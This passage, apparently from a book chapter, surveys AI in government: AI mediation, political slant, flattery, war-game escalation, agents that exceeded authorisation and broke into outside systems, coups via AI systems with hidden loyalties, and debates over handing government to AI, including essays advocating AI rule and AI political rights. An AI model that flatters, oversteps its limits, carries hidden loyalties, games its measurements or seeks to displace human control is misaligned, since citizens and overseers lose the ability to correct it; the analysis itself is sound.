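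The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2024, drafts statements that a small group might agree on. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Each member writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts perhaps 32 statements that the group might accept, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The program counts these predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winning statement. Members criticise it, and the program uses their criticisms to write new drafts. Most of the machine's success came from the simulated election rather than the drafting.

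The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain in April and May 2023, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56 per cent preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. The machine also took seconds rather than the minutes mediators needed, and groups were less divided afterwards. This is a success, but a preference of 56 to 44 is modest, and the mediators were recruited for the study and were not professionals.

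Tessler and colleagues say the machine's first statements gave minorities weight in proportion to their size, and its revised ones gave them somewhat more. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) objects that this was true only on average, because the method of counting votes readily overrides a minority in favor of a slight majority. In the earlier example of the food charity, the method would choose A, which two of the five participants ranked last, over B, which nobody ranked last. The designers could choose a different method, but that would again be a choice about values.

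The later evidence on AI mediators is mixed. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compared 164 disputes. Talks failed in 47 per cent of disputes with an AI mediator, 58 per cent with a human mediator and 54 per cent with none, but these differences could easily be due to chance. The AI reduced negative emotions, while the human mediators did not. In another experiment, reported in *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), an AI passed on minority members' views to hide who held them. The majority discounted the messages because they seemed to come from a machine.

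The machine's main attraction is scale. Tessler and colleagues cite the American rules for allocating donated kidneys, which took 20 years of consultation to rewrite. But *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people still have to read, write and return as the discussion continues, so their attention limits the scale. The machine also produces statements rather than decisions. Even if everyone in a group endorsed "the minimum wage should protect workers without costing jobs", someone would still have to decide what the minimum wage should be.

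### Leanings, wording and flattery

Many people would worry most about an AI politician's own politics, which tests of forecasting and mediation don't measure. In 2024 David Rozado gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 language models, and most of their answers were left of centre. The next year Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed about 10,000 Americans how different models answered 30 political questions. Supporters of both parties perceived a left-wing slant in the answers to many of the questions. Telling a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant.

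AI companies have begun to measure political slant themselves. In November 2025 Anthropic gave six models pairs of requests from opposite political sides and checked whether both got equally helpful answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 per cent of pairs, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 in 95, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89 and Meta's Llama 4 in 66. Anthropic designed the test and used one of its own models as the main grader, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested. The differences between models still suggest that a company can reduce political slant if it tries, and that it could also add slant.

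A model with a consistent bias is easier to deal with than one whose answers change with the wording of the question. Paul Röttger and colleagues found in 2024 that models gave different answers to the same political question depending on how the researchers phrased it and whether they forced a multiple-choice answer. In 2025 Vanessa Cheung and colleagues reported that several models were more likely than people to recommend doing nothing in a moral dilemma, and more likely to answer no. Such a model may answer no both when asked whether to legalise something and when asked whether to keep it illegal. An official could exploit this by choosing the wording that produces the answer they want, or check for it by asking the question in several ways and distrusting any answer that changes.

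Models also tend to tell users what they want to hear. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' behaviour about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. People who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make up, and they trusted the model more. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it was too flattering. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) found a similar pattern when people prepared for negotiations. Affirmation appeared in 37 per cent of the AI's messages and 19 per cent of human mediators' messages. People who talked to the AI then rated the disputed issues as slightly more important, while those who talked to a human rated them as less important. The researchers then rewrote the AI's instructions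 to make it challenge people more.

An AI model that flatters its users can advise both sides of a budget dispute and leave each minister more convinced of their own position, whereas the courtiers who have always flattered rulers each serve one side.

### Simulated crises and budgets

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five language models in charge of imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Newer models did not clearly do better. In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the 21 games, and no model chose to give in completely.

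These games had no human players, so they can't show that people would have been calmer, and a model may take more risks when it detects that it is in a game. Max Lamparth and colleagues gave the same imaginary crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models. The two groups broadly agreed on overall strategy but differed in many particular actions. Some models were more aggressive than the experts, though nobody knows which group's choices would have kept the peace.

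Simulations of resource allocation raise a similar difficulty. *The Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) tested 20 models as rulers who distributed paid work among members of a community. Most favoured the most productive members, even though this produced severe inequality. A model's general ability did not reliably predict how well it did this job, and pressure in the instructions easily changed its choices. Someone who cares mainly about output might approve of most of the models' choices, but would still not want a treasury to change its policy because of the tone of a request.

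### Exceeding instructions

In 2026 the leading laboratories disclosed that their own AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers by themselves, had gone beyond what their developers had authorised. Some agents broke into outside organisations' computers during tests that were meant to be contained. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was in use by early December.

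Breaking into a computer without permission takes considerable skill, so these failures are evidence about the delegate's bias rather than its ability. A system with a bias of 3 and an error variance of 4 brings a loss of 13 (3² + 4), like the educated voters in the earlier example. If its developers eliminate the error variance, the loss is still 9, so a principal whose own decisions bring a loss of 9 gains nothing by delegating to it. Forecasting scores can only show reductions in the error variance.

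The usual remedy for a delegate's uncertain bias is to set limits and leave the delegate free within them. Disobedience also weakens this remedy, because a limit such as a cap on defence spending works only if the delegate respects it. Many of these failures happened in demanding security tests, sometimes with ordinary safeguards switched off, and officials exceed their powers too. But a government would give its AI system more authority than a laboratory gives a test agent, and would probably watch it less closely.

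### Whether to believe the machine

Philosophers disagree about what people should do with the answers of an AI system that has a better record than any human expert in its field. Benjamin Lange, in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), accepts that some systems could count as "artificial epistemic authorities". He would treat such a system's answer as one strong piece of evidence to weigh with the rest, partly because machines often give no sign of when they are failing. He rejects the view that the answer should replace people's own reasoning, as Raz said legitimate orders should.

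The two views can lead to the same choice and still differ in practice. Suppose a system picks the better of two policies 80 per cent of the time and an official does so 60 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When the system and the official agree, they are right about 86 per cent of the time. When they disagree, the system is right about 73 per cent of the time, so the official should still follow it. But only an official who still forms her own opinion can tell these cases apart and ask for a second look when the risk of error is nearly twice as high.

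Andrea Ferrario and colleagues argued in 2024 that an AI system cannot be a genuine expert, however accurate it is, because expertise requires understanding. They allow that a person who uses the system well might become an expert together with it. Whether machines understand anything is still in dispute, but a government may not need to settle it, because a tool can be reliable without understanding, as a barometer is for a farmer. Understanding matters more when conditions change, because someone who knows why a method works is more likely to notice when it has stopped working.

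All this assumes that the system has a track record. Governments can build one for forecasts, but for many political decisions nobody agrees on the right answer even afterwards. A council that closes a small school can check whether pupils' journeys became longer and their exam results improved, but not whether the better results justified an extra ten minutes on the bus. Researchers have often scored such decisions by approval, using votes in Democratic AI and users' preferences for the Habermas Machine. Approval is useful evidence, but the research on flattery shows that people also approve of advice that makes them behave worse.

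Asking more AI models helps less when they make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. The jury theorem assumes that errors are independent. If 100 advisers each have an error variance of 9 and their errors are independent, the variance of their average is 0.09. If every pair of errors has a correlation of one half, the variance is about 4.5, and another thousand advisers would barely reduce it. If the advisers are 100 copies of one model that all make the same mistakes, the variance is still 9. In the summer Metaculus contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than the top ten, though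 probably more because of the weaker bots than because of shared mistakes.

Citizens might instead listen to an AI system argue its case, but they would learn little about whether it is right from finding it convincing. Goldman already doubted that a layperson could learn much from hearing experts debate, and AI makes the problem worse. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. In a 2025 study of almost 77,000 people, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

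Whether an AI system persuades people depends on what its developer builds it to do. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues gave some people arguing about politics online an assistant that suggested more considerate wording. Their opponents rated the conversations as better, and nobody's policy positions changed. A government could insist on systems of this kind, provided that someone outside the government could check what it had installed.

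### Losing practice

People who use AI advice can get better at a task or lose the ability to do it. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues found in 2024 that an AI assistant made ordinary people's forecasts roughly a quarter more accurate, even when they had designed it to be overconfident. But Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments the same year and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining the two helped mainly where people were already better than the AI, presumably because they could tell when to ignore it.

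A medical study published in 2025 examined whether doctors lose skill after they start using AI. Doctors at four Polish clinics found precancerous growths in 28 per cent of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI to help detect them, and in 22 per cent of those done without the AI afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. If the rest is a loss of skill, it happened within a few months.

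Bakunin feared that scientists in power would keep the public ignorant on purpose. An AI system could make a government equally dependent without anyone intending it, because officials who get out of practice have more reason to delegate even if the system has not improved. Regular practice without the system would slow the loss of skill, as it does for airline pilots who occasionally fly by hand, but it costs money and produces some worse decisions.

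### Untested ministers

A defender of AI rule can reply that it is unfair to reject AI systems for faults that researchers have never looked for in ministers. No cabinet states its forecasts as probabilities and lets researchers score them, as Tetlock's experts did. No one has asked a finance minister the same question in ten different wordings to see whether her answer changes, or measured how much more often her advisers agree with her than strangers would. Voters know which party she belongs to, but not how much this distorts her reading of the evidence.

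This reply is right about the comparison, and it answers anyone who treats a list of AI failures as proof that people judge better. But it does not establish the superiority premise, because not knowing how well ministers judge is no evidence that a machine would judge better. Some democracies have run courts, armies and budgets for more than a century, through wars and depressions, and their history shows roughly how badly they fail and how people get rid of a bad government. By contrast, AI systems have a few years of test scores, mostly on short tasks, and those scores apply only partly to each new model.

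The obvious remedy is to test officials and AI systems on the same questions. Since 2020 the British government has run an internal forecasting tournament called Cosmic Bazaar, in which officials from many departments predict events and receive scores. It could enter an AI system in the tournament, add questions about what each proposed policy would do, and score the forecasts for the policies it adopts. After a few years ministers would know whether the system predicts hospital waiting lists better than the health department does, though they would still have to decide how much to spend on shortening the lists.

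## The dispute over handing government to AI, 2025 to December 2026

Testing officials and AI systems on the same questions would show which judge better. In 2025 two groups of researchers warned that people could lose control of their governments even if AI systems judged well and followed instructions.

### Losing control by sensible steps

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Elections give the public some direct control, but rulers also look after people whose work they depend on.

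The process begins when a company replaces its staff with AI systems that do the same work more cheaply. Its competitors have to follow or lose business. Wages then make up a smaller share of the economy, so companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want. Governments start to collect most of their revenue from AI companies and use AI in place of civil servants and police. In the United States, individual income and payroll taxes supply more than 80 per cent of federal revenue, so a long general strike would be ruinous. If these taxes supplied only 10 per cent, the government could wait for the strikers to give up. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to those that live off oil and don't much need their citizens' goodwill.

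People could vote to stop this, but the companies with most of the money would lobby against them, and AI systems would write much of the news that voters read. Each loss of influence would make the next harder to resist. This could happen without any machine rebelling or anyone wanting it, and Kulveit and colleagues think the result could become irreversible.

Pensioners seem to be a counterexample, because they do little paid work and many governments treat them well. They can vote, and so could everyone else after AI took over the work. But votes matter only if soldiers, judges and officials respect the result of an election. If machines did those jobs, whether the result was respected would depend on whom the machines obeyed.

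### Coups without soldiers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, took up that problem in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025). A leader who wants to seize power today needs thousands of people to cooperate, and they may refuse. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. AI soldiers and officials will refuse orders only if someone has designed them to do so.

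Davidson and colleagues describe several ways to exploit this. A president could have military AI systems built to obey him personally. An engineer could give a system a hidden loyalty, so that it behaved normally until the armed forces depended on it and then acted on that loyalty. The few people in charge of the most advanced system could keep it for themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons.

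Suppose a coup needs the help of 20 commanders, and each has an even chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 agree is about one in a million. If 20 copies of one AI system command the units instead, they will probably all give the same answer, so the chance that all 20 agree is close to one in two.

The researchers want AI systems to refuse to help with coups, outsiders to check them for hidden loyalties, and more than one person to control the most capable ones. But a system that can refuse to help with a coup can also disobey a president, so even this defence gives AI systems some power over the government.

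### Alexander's case for handover

Scott Alexander, a blogger whom many AI researchers read, thinks the danger of coups is a reason to give machines more power. In *Against Against Handover* (Astral Codex Ten, October 2026), he first separates two ideas that critics often confuse. Successionists want AI systems to rule even if this harms or kills people. One of them is the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, whom Teslo (2026) quotes in *Handing over humanity* as describing humans as a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main one. Supporters of handover want AI systems to govern because they think this would serve human interests. Alexander calls successionism very bad and finds handover plausible.

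Alexander thinks handing government to AI sounds wrong mainly to people who see the state as the highest expression of a nation's life. To a liberal, he says, the state is a provider of services such as public order and redistribution. If robots collect rubbish more safely than people do, cities will use robots, and he sees no reason to exempt the president, who is supposed to be a public servant. In the 1930s, Hubbert and Scott compared government to a telephone company. Alexander's comparison has the same weakness as theirs, because a government also has to decide which services to provide and who pays for them.

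Alexander describes five kinds of handover, from weakest to strongest. In the weakest, which he calls "Kemalist AI", people still make the laws but military AI systems are loyal to democracy itself. He reaches this proposal by elimination. If the machines obey the president, the president can stage a coup at any time. If they act only when the president, the Speaker of the House and the military chiefs all agree, those few people can divide power among themselves. Requiring 51 per cent of voters to approve each order would prevent this, but he doubts anyone will set up such a system. Democracy is safe now because individual soldiers believe in it, so he would build AI soldiers that believe in it too. He accepts that democracy would then rest on the machines' values, but says it already rests on soldiers' values.

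Turkish officers overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, seeing themselves as guardians of the republic that Mustafa Kemal Atatürk had founded. AI soldiers would likewise have to decide what counts as a threat to democracy. When a president defies a court and accuses it of exceeding its powers, each side will claim to be defending the constitution. Human officers might split, but identical machines would all take the same side. A safer version would use systems from several makers and let them refuse clearly illegal orders but never act on their own, so elected people would still govern.

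Alexander next proposes letting an AI run for president. He imagines an army of honest machines serving psychopaths who win elections with AI-written propaganda, and thinks people would be tempted to let the machines rule instead.

In the third, the "Parliament of Angels", each citizen trains an AI representative by writing essays, answering a questionnaire or naming a favourite pundit. The representatives negotiate and vote as their citizens would if better informed, and citizens can overrule their own representatives. It resembles Hidalgo's plan for personal bots, but Alexander worries more about trickery. He says that interest groups in California try to pass measures like an "End Homelessness Act" that spends one cent on homelessness and $10 billion on the group. An AI representative would read the full text of such a measure. But if one company's model represented 60 per cent of voters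 and a slight bias in it changed one in 20 of their votes, 3 per cent of the total vote would switch sides, enough to turn a defeat by 52 to 48 into a victory.

The strongest proposal is called "God". Teslo quotes Alexander as saying that if people were convinced that a godlike AI was fully aligned, they might as well tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". She asks how anyone could be convinced of that, and when most of humanity would get to consent.

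### Machines that would revise their values

Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference asked people only to believe a wiser machine. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, doubts that people would act on an AI's moral advice, and so wants AI systems to make most high-stakes decisions themselves. The essay, written during a stay at Forethought and published in June, argues that AI systems could be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster than people, and that they would change their values when they found good moral arguments for doing so.

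Much of the case rests on how much good the future could hold. If technology could one day support enormous numbers of happy minds, a civilisation with slightly wrong values might miss more than 90 per cent of the good it could do. Before handing government to AI systems, people should see strong evidence that the systems have no hidden aims, hold stable preferences, are good at philosophy, and have done well at smaller jobs such as running a company.

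But the machine would govern the same people who would ignore its moral advice. If they reject its conclusions after hearing the reasons, it can act only by overruling them. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the quality of decisions may matter more than who makes them, and suggests a compromise in which humans keep control of nearby resources while machines direct the rest of space.

The essay also suggests giving AI systems political rights. They could become so numerous that they would eventually make nearly all decisions, which the blogger considers consistent with the liberal tradition. But anyone with enough computers can copy an AI system. If every copy had a vote, a company could win an election by buying more computers. To prevent this, a state would have to decide which copies counted as separate minds.

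### Ball's silent consensus

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser on AI, attacked the idea of handing government to AI in a lecture at Harvard on 22 October 2026. He published a version in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, and OpenAI posted it on its website as *The Silent Consensus*, with a note that the views were his.

Ball uses "silent consensus" to mean a widespread expectation in the AI industry that machines will come to run companies and governments. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this expectation because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. His account of how it could happen resembles Kulveit's. Once a company's AI systems do almost everything better than people, its human managers will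 only slow it down, and competition will push them aside. Even if the machines are kind, he says, people will be like passengers in a very nice car who have no control over where it is going.

Ball mainly argues that a person's right to direct her own life does not depend on her being the wisest. She does not lose that right when her neighbour has better judgement, so she should not lose it when a machine does. This argument does not rely on machines being stupid. Ball thinks it is complacent to claim that AI lacks genuine understanding, since AI systems are making progress on problems that people have failed to solve for centuries.

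Like Estlund's question about what makes an expert the boss, Ball's argument defeats the claim that wisdom alone entitles a machine to rule. It is less effective against an elected AI, because its voters keep their standing as citizens. Ball would need to add that their votes would soon stop mattering, which is a claim about who would have power, not about who deserves it.

Ball also argues that civilisation belongs to humans because they built it. This may explain why people should own their institutions, but they could own them and still have AI run them. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI* agrees with his conclusion but says he doesn't explain what makes human life valuable. It also reports that his remedies include limiting the most powerful AI to a trusted few, and objects that this could give a handful of companies a monopoly. OpenAI, which employs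 Ball, would probably be one of them, so it has an interest in his proposed remedy as well as in the wider question.

### The Axios report

On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees had reached a similar consensus. According to unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, these employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Executives at rival companies were pushing back.

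Mills connected this view to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei had said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and in a 2024 essay had imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources. But he has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson said that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

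Mills also cited an old company slide that mentioned a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The newsletter Obsolete gives a longer version, in which Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan asks what the company's vision for a better world is and puts the phrase in brackets. The slide is weak evidence of a plan because it only poses a question, but Obsolete reasonably asks whether Kaplan disavows the phrase.

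Amodei replied the same day in a long post, which NDTV Profit reproduces. He called governance by AI a terrible idea and said it was absurd to think that he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He doubted this, but said that even if it were true, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He wrote that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

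Amodei distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug, where he thinks automation is often good but sometimes needs limits. In particular, he does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build its own successors without meaningful human supervision. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) found the reply consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reported that Axios stood by its story. The denial and the report could both be true, because a chief executive may reject a view that is common among his staff.

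Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have "agency over the future" and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that nobody should be "okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he also thought avoiding a handover would probably require the whole industry to change course.

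Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, repeated his old prediction that people will be "like pet Labradors" to superintelligent machines. NDTV Profit takes this as a warning. But Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, quotes an October post in which Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars a great success for a "biological bootloader". Many readers of the post thought he was welcoming humanity's replacement.

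All these companies compete to sell AI systems that do more work with less supervision. Anthropic had also just sold shares to the public for the first time. On the day of the dispute, its stock fell below its price on the first day of trading (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). About 8 in 10 Americans want the government to keep AI under human control, so executives had little to gain by defending the handover of government to AI. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, which has invested in OpenAI, agreed with him on this, according to Constantin (2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*).

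Decisions that cost a company money are better evidence than its statements. Amodei says that Anthropic risked its future by refusing to let its models be used in autonomous weapons, and that no other AI company did the same. He has also said that democracies may one day need such weapons.

### A perfect candidate

Alexander's most direct challenge to people like Ball and Amodei is an imaginary 2028 election in which four well-known politicians run against Claude 10, a perfectly aligned AI that is cleverer than any of them, cannot lie, wants only to serve the public, and agrees with you on policy more than they do. He asks whether you would vote for it, and complains that most people reject the premise and insist that the AI must have a hidden flaw.

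If voters do accept the example, several objections become weaker. Estlund's question has an answer if the AI wins a fair election, because the voters made it boss. Amodei's comparison with autocracy is also less convincing, because an elected AI, unlike an autocrat, would have to leave office after losing an election. His argument is strongest against an AI that rules without a vote or cannot be removed.

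But voters could not tell that the candidate was perfectly aligned. Suppose 100 AI candidates all appear perfectly aligned but only ten are. A test that passes all ten and catches 80 per cent of the flawed ones will still pass 18 flawed candidates, so a candidate that passes is more likely to be flawed than not. The test would also miss any flaw that appears only once the system has power. Alexander points out that a woodworking machine can cut a perfect right angle although people cannot, but a carpenter can check that angle with a set square, and nobody has a comparable tool for checking an AI's motives.

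Alexander could reply, correctly, that voters can't see into human candidates either. But a dishonest human president still needs other people to carry out his orders, while an AI president commanding AI soldiers and officials might not. A presidential term also lasts four years, and AI companies release new models every few months, so voters would have to decide whether they had elected one particular model or whatever the company supplied next.

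### From driving to governing

According to Mills, supporters of handing decisions to AI often compare it to letting cars drive themselves. They argue that once statistics show that machines drive more safely than people, it makes sense for people to drive much less. Obsolete accepts part of this argument, and says that letting people perform surgery could become unethical if robots were always better at it.

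The comparison with self-driving cars depends on a long record of similar cases. In the United States, a little over one person dies on the roads for every 100 million miles driven. Human drivers would be expected to cause three or four deaths over 300 million miles, so if self-driving cars covered that distance without a death, that would be good evidence that they were safer. No country has fought enough wars or written enough constitutions to test a machine in the same way. Like Plato's comparison of the state to a ship, this one also leaves out that a government has to choose its goals as well as achieve them.

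Obsolete also distinguishes individuals who choose to give particular decisions to machines from a small group of technologists who make that choice for everyone, permanently. Someone who dislikes self-driving cars can take the train, but can't opt out of an AI government without leaving the country.

Amodei's distinction between tasks and government answers the comparison with cars, but it is hard to maintain. Choosing whom to audit for tax and drafting a regulation are both tasks, yet a government that automated enough such tasks would have little left to decide. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026), a paper on machines with much greater abilities than the people they govern, describes how even a strictly limited system could gain power. Each extension of its powers could be lawful and popular. Legislatures might give it new areas because it had done well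 in the old ones. It might exceed its powers in an emergency and receive approval afterwards because it had helped. Areas of policy also overlap, so a system responsible for epidemics would soon have reason to control borders and schools.

### Handovers that cannot be undone

Alexander accepts that his weakest proposal would be more final than relying on human soldiers, but he thinks refusing it carries a permanent risk too. With advanced enough technology, a dictator might never lose power, so defenders of freedom have to stop every attempt to seize it.

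If rulers with obedient AI armies had a 1 per cent chance each year of permanently seizing power, the total risk would reach 20 per cent in about 22 years. After that, it would exceed the risk of a handover with a single 20 per cent chance of failure, which is a reason to hand over. But a country that refuses this year can still hand over next year, perhaps to a better system, and it could not reverse a permanent handover. Laws and divided control could also lower the yearly risk, making it safer to wait.

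In an emergency, the Roman republic could give a dictator great power for up to six months. Rost cites Cincinnatus, who is said to have won his war and resigned within sixteen days in 458 BC. Rost thinks this worked because a dictator was not much abler than other Romans, lived among them, and had reason to fear the consequences of staying on. The safeguard eventually failed, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

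A mandate for an AI system could similarly end on a fixed date unless a parliament renewed it. This would protect people only if they could still run the country without the system and the system did not stop them. Bentham's Bulldog wants AI systems that never lock in their values. That would keep a system from being stuck with a mistake, but it would not help people remove a system whose values had changed for the worse.

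### Who writes the values

An army loyal to democracy needs a written definition of democracy that covers, for example, whether a large majority may abolish the courts. AI companies currently write such documents themselves. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude that sets out the values it wants the model to have. Obsolete notes that the company once worked with a nonprofit to collect suggestions from about 1,000 Americans, though the company decided how to use them.

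In a podcast in February, Amodei said that representative governments might eventually have a say in the constitution, but not yet, because legislatures are so slow. When asked on CBS in September whether he would give up the technology to the government, he favoured some joint oversight by several elected governments, which he said would take years to arrange. Legislatures are slow, but he also said that autocracy's advantages, including speed, could not justify it.

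Obsolete's deeper objection is that a democratic process would start by deciding whether to build such machines at all, and no public has voted to build them. AI companies could answer that nobody voted for railways or the internet, and that elected governments are free to regulate AI or ban it. But some AI developers have said their work might kill everyone, which the inventors of railways did not. Obsolete asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who had developed the first nuclear weapons and was merely open to governments having a say in their use.

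Rule by philosophically reflective machines would not remove the problem, because their makers, like those of Lechterman's algocrat, would still have to decide which arguments the machines should accept. At this stage, people unknown to the public could also give the machines the hidden loyalties that Davidson and colleagues fear.

### Authority over something far more capable

Even if a public wrote the values itself, it would still need to know whether the machine was following them. Rost argues that theories of government assume "cognitive comparability", meaning that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds, so citizens can follow a government's reasons, judge its record and object when it abuses its power. He asks what would happen if a machine far more capable than any person were given a limited role, such as monitoring global dangers, under a mandate that people could withdraw.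 He assumes it would at least try to do its job.

Rost tests whether the system has a right to its authority, has to answer for what it does, accepts correction, leaves people free of arbitrary power, stays within its limits, and can fail without making everything else fail. He finds lasting problems with four of the six. Independent courts might keep the system within its limits, and using several systems might contain a failure. But he thinks no existing theory explains how people could accept reasons they cannot understand, or be free of arbitrary power when nobody can effectively challenge the system.

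His most useful point is that different safeguards could fail together. If a central bank explains itself badly, lawmakers can still question its governor or appoint a new one. If three independent checks each miss a fault one time in five, all three miss it one time in 125. But with a far more capable machine, all three checks would depend on whether the overseers could judge its work. If they could not, the checks might all miss the fault together, one time in five.

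Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning that they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. Better tools may make hidden reasoning visible. But he expects a superintelligent system to reason in ways people couldn't follow, because it would lose much of its advantage if it used only arguments they could understand.

This may be too pessimistic, since checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Few people can quickly find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to make 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 does. Some public decisions are partly like this, such as a train timetable that must avoid clashes, but a plan to prevent a war over the next thirty years is not. People could judge the machine by results instead, as Raz's account of authority suggests, but Rost warns that it could learn to influence the measurements. For example, it might shorten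 hospital waiting lists by making them harder to join.

Critics could say that Rost's answer was inevitable, because he tests a machine that nobody can understand against theories that require understanding. He replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions, with central banks doing fairly well and secret sentencing software doing badly. This shows that the tests are not useless, but it does not quite meet the objection, since none of those institutions was incomprehensible by definition. His conclusion is therefore best read as conditional on machines becoming that hard to understand. (Rost directs an organisation that studies how to govern advanced AI.)

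### Opposing handover without an alternative

By December, many people at leading AI companies had publicly rejected handover. Mowshowitz reports that Jan Leike, who joined Anthropic in 2024 to work on alignment, disavowed Ball's silent consensus. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, wants people to stay in control by using trustworthy AI systems to monitor other AI systems and keep ahead of dangerous ones. He also thinks the industry will quickly lose control if it continues on its present path. His plan would require a limit on the speed of progress, and Mowshowitz says he does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

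An OpenAI employee who writes under the name roon argued that opposing handover in principle is easy but may not be enough. He wrote that the organisations that have committed themselves to AI have been the most successful, so organisations of every kind end up giving more of themselves to it. This is Kulveit's mechanism, and the people involved can see it happening.

Mowshowitz opposes handover, but he thinks every alternative he has seen is worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI at all. He accuses the companies of talking about democracy in the hope that someone, perhaps a wiser AI, will work out the details later. Not building superintelligent AI has a problem that Goertzel raised in 2011, because a country that stops has to trust its rivals to stop too. But governments that could not enforce a ban would probably find it just as hard to make every rival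 build its AI army to be loyal to democracy.

Whichever answer is right, outsiders need to know how much the companies have already handed over to AI. Mowshowitz writes that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wants governments to obtain reports on how much of their AI development the companies have automated. Such reports could also include how often the people nominally in charge reject the systems' proposals.
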